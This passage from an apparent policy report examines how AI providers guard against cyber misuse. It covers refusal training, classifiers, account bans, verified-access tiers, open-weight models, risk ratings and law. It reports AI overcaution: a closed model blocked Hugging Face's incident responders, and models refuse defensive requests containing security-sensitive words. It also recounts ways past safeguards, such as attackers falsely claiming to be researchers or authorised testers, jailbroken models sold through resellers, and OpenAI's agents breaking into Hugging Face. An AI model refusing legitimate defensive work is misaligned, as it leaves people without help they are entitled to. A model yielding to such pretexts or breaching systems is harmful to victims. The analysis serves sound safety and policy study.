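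Researchers should score toolmaking and target triage separately. A tool should be tested on a machine that its maker has never seen. To test triage, researchers could build several simulated organisations, decide in advance what each one holds, and give participants time to investigate only a few. The score would compare participants' choices with the best ones available. A single total is not enough, because Yu and colleagues' undirected agent collected more points than most people in the trial but spent its time in the wrong part of the network.

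## Can providers prevent misuse without disarming defenders

A provider could stop nearly all misuse by making its model refuse all security work, but it is much harder to stop attackers while keeping the model useful to people who test, repair and investigate systems. Providers therefore combine several safeguards that act at different times and use different information.

### Where each safeguard acts

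Providers train models to decline harmful requests. For an agent, this training has to cover actions as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated environments in which the model learns to avoid actions that could meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. Trained refusals need no other software, but the model has to judge each request from the conversation alone.

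Classifiers examine requests and answers while the model works. OpenAI's first classifier quickly scans every conversation to identify only its subject, such as cybersecurity. It passes anything relevant to a slower model, which works out what kind of help the answer would give and blocks the riskiest kinds. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. If these classifiers detect signs that harmful text is coming, the system holds the text back until another check finishes.

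Anthropic does something similar with Fable, the version of its strongest model that anyone can buy. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the first of Fable's two stages also screens activations. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards blocked cybersecurity tasks or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Investigators look at what an account does over a longer period, because a customer can split an attack into permissible steps and spread them over several sessions or accounts. When an account passes a certain level of risk, OpenAI's systems review it more closely, and sometimes a person does too. The company may then monitor the account more, make the model refuse a wider range of its requests, or ban it. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that Google disables attackers' accounts and uses what it learns from them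 to improve Gemini and its classifiers. Investigation can reveal a pattern that no single request would, but it often comes late. Several groups that Anthropic stopped had already taken their victims' data.

Verified access relaxes the other safeguards for people who have shown who they are and what work they do. It is the only one of these measures meant mainly to help defenders.

### Why intent is hard to read

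A model usually has only the user's word that a system's owner has given permission. Late in 2025, a Chinese state group known as APT31 told Gemini it was a security researcher and had it analyse test results for specific American targets. Google's analysts wrote that this "blurs the line" between a routine security assessment and malicious reconnaissance. The group's requests triggered Gemini's safety responses, but Google's wider action depended on the attackers' mistakes in hiding their activity.

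The same analysts found malware they call HONESTCUE, which asked Gemini for a piece of code and then ran the reply. They thought the request would probably look harmless to anyone who didn't know malware had sent it. A more accurate classifier would not help much in such a case, because the evidence of bad intent is not in the text.

Attackers are also rare among people who ask about security, so even an accurate classifier stops more honest users than attackers. Suppose attackers send 100 of every 100,000 security requests, and a classifier flags 95% of those and 1% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 95 requests from attackers and 999 legitimate ones. A slower second check that cleared 90% of the flagged legitimate requests and kept 95% of the flagged attacker requests would leave about 100 legitimate requests and 90 from attackers still flagged.

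These invented numbers illustrate why providers use two stages and still block a good deal of legitimate work. A provider can reduce false alarms further by raising the threshold for blocking, but it will then miss more attackers.

### Measured refusal rates

OpenAI tested its models alone, without classifiers, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% for GPT-5.5.

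The improvement is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it. OpenAI had other models write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. It also used some of the same attacking models to train Astra, but guarded against this by taking half the test prompts from an attacker not used in training.

Cybersecurity was also Astra's weakest area. It refused 94.7% to 98.3% of the prompts about biological weapons and violence. The prompts may have differed in difficulty, but a lower score is unsurprising in a field where so many requests have a legitimate use.

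A model with a 91.5% refusal rate can still give unsafe help to an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse a similar one. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra against attackers that adapted to its answers, and counted Astra as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. Repeated attempts also give the classifiers and investigators more chances to notice the account.

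OpenAI then attacked the model and its other safeguards together. Previously reported jailbreaks produced no working exploits on ExploitBench. New searches found jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them. In one part of these searches, running Astra alone took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an AI chip.

Four outside firms also looked for jailbreaks, with more information about how the safeguards responded than a customer would have. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a jailbreak to obtain forbidden help and leave the model capable enough to use. This is better evidence than a company's own test, although OpenAI chose the firms and set the criteria. OpenAI thinks any model of this kind probably has some jailbreaks that work across many requests, and it aims to make finding one slow and expensive.

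Anthropic's best-known figure is for a new classifier, which blocks the jailbreak behind the June export controls in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That is a good result, but Anthropic knew about the technique when it built the classifier, so we can't infer how well the classifier would block a new one. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

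Anthropic notes that safeguards greatly reduce what Fable and Mythos will do for an attacker. This may well be why it found no one using either model for malicious hacking in the period its September report covers. But Fable was generally available for only about two months of that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

Evidence from a real attacker is less encouraging, though it comes from models older than Fable and Astra. Claude and Codex blocked only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions from the man who broke into 14 companies. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 solved none of the tasks with OpenAI's normal filters on, but the researchers had asked openly for exploits, while the attacker claimed to be doing authorised testing. A safeguard that works very well against open requests can therefore still do badly against a plausible lie.

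### Verified access for professionals

Anthropic first made Mythos available to about 200 trusted organisations under Project Glasswing. It now sells one underlying model in two forms, as its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for applicants the company has approved.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

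| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

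Individual applicants need a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs evidence of its work, such as a recognised accreditation. Smaller firms without accreditation can instead show that they have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and have done recent work for a client. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

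OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a similar scheme, which the company started in February 2026 and now calls Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for defensive work, and its Red tier is for penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals can apply only for Blue and must sign in with a physical security key.

In OpenAI's own tests, approval for Blue access raised the share of requests to write a proof of concept that Astra completed from 2.4% under standard safeguards to 92%. Its completion rate for simulated attacks on a client's behalf rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Some restrictions remained, since even with Blue access Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cybersecurity tasks.

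The test shows that OpenAI can make its strongest model, Astra, useful to defenders, but most approved defenders don't yet have the version tested. Blue customers get Astra with its standard safeguards. OpenAI reserves Astra's reduced refusals for Red customers, although it is working on extending them to Blue. A Blue customer who needs a proof of concept can switch to a weaker model, such as GPT-6 Sol.

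Many small organisations would struggle to use these models even if they were approved for access, so OpenAI lets security companies do the work for them. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) lists partners including Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, which use the models for their customers without handing over access. Depending on the work, safeguards include an agreed scope, logs and human oversight. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to a programme that prioritises defenders with few resources, such as water systems, local governments and community banks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*.

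### The responders whom a closed model refused

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they left a record of thousands of actions. Hugging Face's engineers first tried to use a closed AI model as an agent to help them work out what had happened, but its safeguards blocked their requests. They then succeeded with an open model that they ran on their own machines.

The request was bound to look suspicious. A responder investigating an intrusion has to show the model an attacker's commands and ask what they do, and an attacker who wants to repeat them would ask much the same thing. Campbell and colleagues found that models refuse defensive requests more often when the requests contain security-sensitive words, which suggests that the engineers' experience was part of a wider pattern.

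Verified access now covers this kind of work, but a company has to apply before it needs help. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. One of the GTG-50014 criminals went from a stolen key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A company that applies after noticing such an intrusion will probably have to investigate it with whatever model it already has.

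Applicants without an exemption must also let Anthropic keep records of their use so that it can watch for misuse by approved users. But responders' records may contain a victim's passwords or private files, which the responders may have promised not to share. They can avoid sharing this data with Anthropic by running an open model on their own machines.

Both companies accept that their safeguards block legitimate work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it expected the model's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. Anthropic likewise chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor.

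ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that Anthropic had cut false positives by 60%. That could mean wrongly blocking two requests in a hundred instead of five, but the percentage alone doesn't give the actual rate. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model.

Anthropic's Red Team Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Red also exclude penetration testers who work alone, however good their record. These testers often work for the small organisations that cheap attacks are likely to reach. Companies are easier to check and hold responsible, which is a reason for the rule, but it favours defenders who are already well organised.

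### Stolen accounts and resellers

Identity checks establish who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. The GTG-50014 criminals stole an AI key from a victim and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The provider could have checked the key's owner thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

Verified accounts are especially attractive to thieves because the safeguards on them are weaker. Anthropic's programme therefore makes members replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will not allow long-lived keys. A seven-day key would have given those criminals access for a week at most, unless they could steal its replacement too. OpenAI requires approved individuals to sign in with a physical key, so a thief who has only the password can't sign in. But these rules don't protect ordinary accounts, which are far more numerous,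 and most of the attackers in published cases did not need special access.

Resellers also make misuse harder to prevent, because the provider sees the reseller's account and not the people behind it. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Xanthorox, for example, relied partly on jailbroken commercial models, although the service claimed to run on its own model. Its customers could use those commercial models without opening an account with the companies that made them.

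OpenAI lets businesses that serve many people attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that it can act against one user without cutting off the rest. This works if the business is honest, but a criminal reseller could omit the identifiers or make them up. OpenAI also forbids customers to resell Daybreak access, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers prompt a verified model directly.

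A service like Xanthorox still depends on the companies whose models it uses. If those companies find its accounts, they can cut off all its customers at once. They can't cut off criminals who have downloaded a model.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model can't screen users' requests or ban their accounts, and users can train the model further to remove its refusals. The developer's best opportunity to limit misuse comes before release, when it decides what the model learns.

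The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. This is unsurprising, because an agent that can read unfamiliar code, find bugs and test fixes already has much of what it needs to write an exploit. To remove more of the hacking skill, a developer would probably have to give up some of the programming skill its customers want.

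The reduction could still matter. The model failed twice as often, and those failures compound in a long attack, where each step depends on the one before. If an attack took five steps and the model had an independent chance of success at each, equal to its rate in the test, its chance of completing all five would fall from about 61% to 35%. However, an attacker with the weights could try to train the missing knowledge back in. Defenders also lose that knowledge, and a developer that removes it from the only version of the model can't restore it for approved users by changing a setting.

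Open-weight models also weaken the case for strict limits on closed ones. AISI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind closed models on one of its ranges. If that gap persists, restricting a closed model mostly delays attackers' access to its abilities. Defenders can use those seven months to fix the flaws the stronger model can find, but the delay helps them much less if the restriction also keeps them from using that model.

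### How a risk rating changes what a company does

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous abilities, requires stricter safeguards as a model becomes more capable. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits of every severity level for them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

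OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so. In one of the tests behind that decision, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack in 29 hours. The test build turned out to lack some of the browser's normal protections, so OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Experts supervised for safety but gave the model no ideas.

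Because of the rating, OpenAI began taking precautions before any customer had access. It encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all the model's tool use inside the company, and paused work that did not meet the new rules. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The company had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back certain larger training runs until 28 August. For customers, it strengthened the model's refusals and limited access to its most advanced abilities.

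The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did, at some cost to the company. But OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after first saying that the model might be Critical. An internal group reviewed the safeguards and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI therefore defined the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the safeguards for a model that it wanted to sell.

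AISI's result on the Zero Energy range supports the rating, but not OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards are adequate. To check that judgement, an outside tester, ideally one OpenAI doesn't pay, would need to test the model as customers use it.

### What laws and voluntary commitments require

In the United States, most national commitments are voluntary. President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later.

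An auditor could provide the independent check that company ratings lack if it examines how well the safeguards work as well as whether the company followed its own procedures. The agreement covers no Chinese developers, so it does not apply to models such as Kimi.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not set a minimum refusal rate. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most cases in this report would fall outside that part of the definition, because a person chose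 the targets or supervised the work, and the damage was smaller.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to imposing a duty to prevent misuse. Since August 2025, it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Companies can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which lists offensive cyber capability as one of these risks. The duty also applies to open-weight models, although a provider can do little about copies already downloaded. The Act leaves providers considerable freedom to choose safeguards, and neither it nor the California law gives a blocked defender a right to access.

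Courts may end up deciding which safeguards are adequate. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. OpenAI says later testing suggests that the safeguards on its public products at the time, which were stricter than those in the original test, would have prevented the attack.
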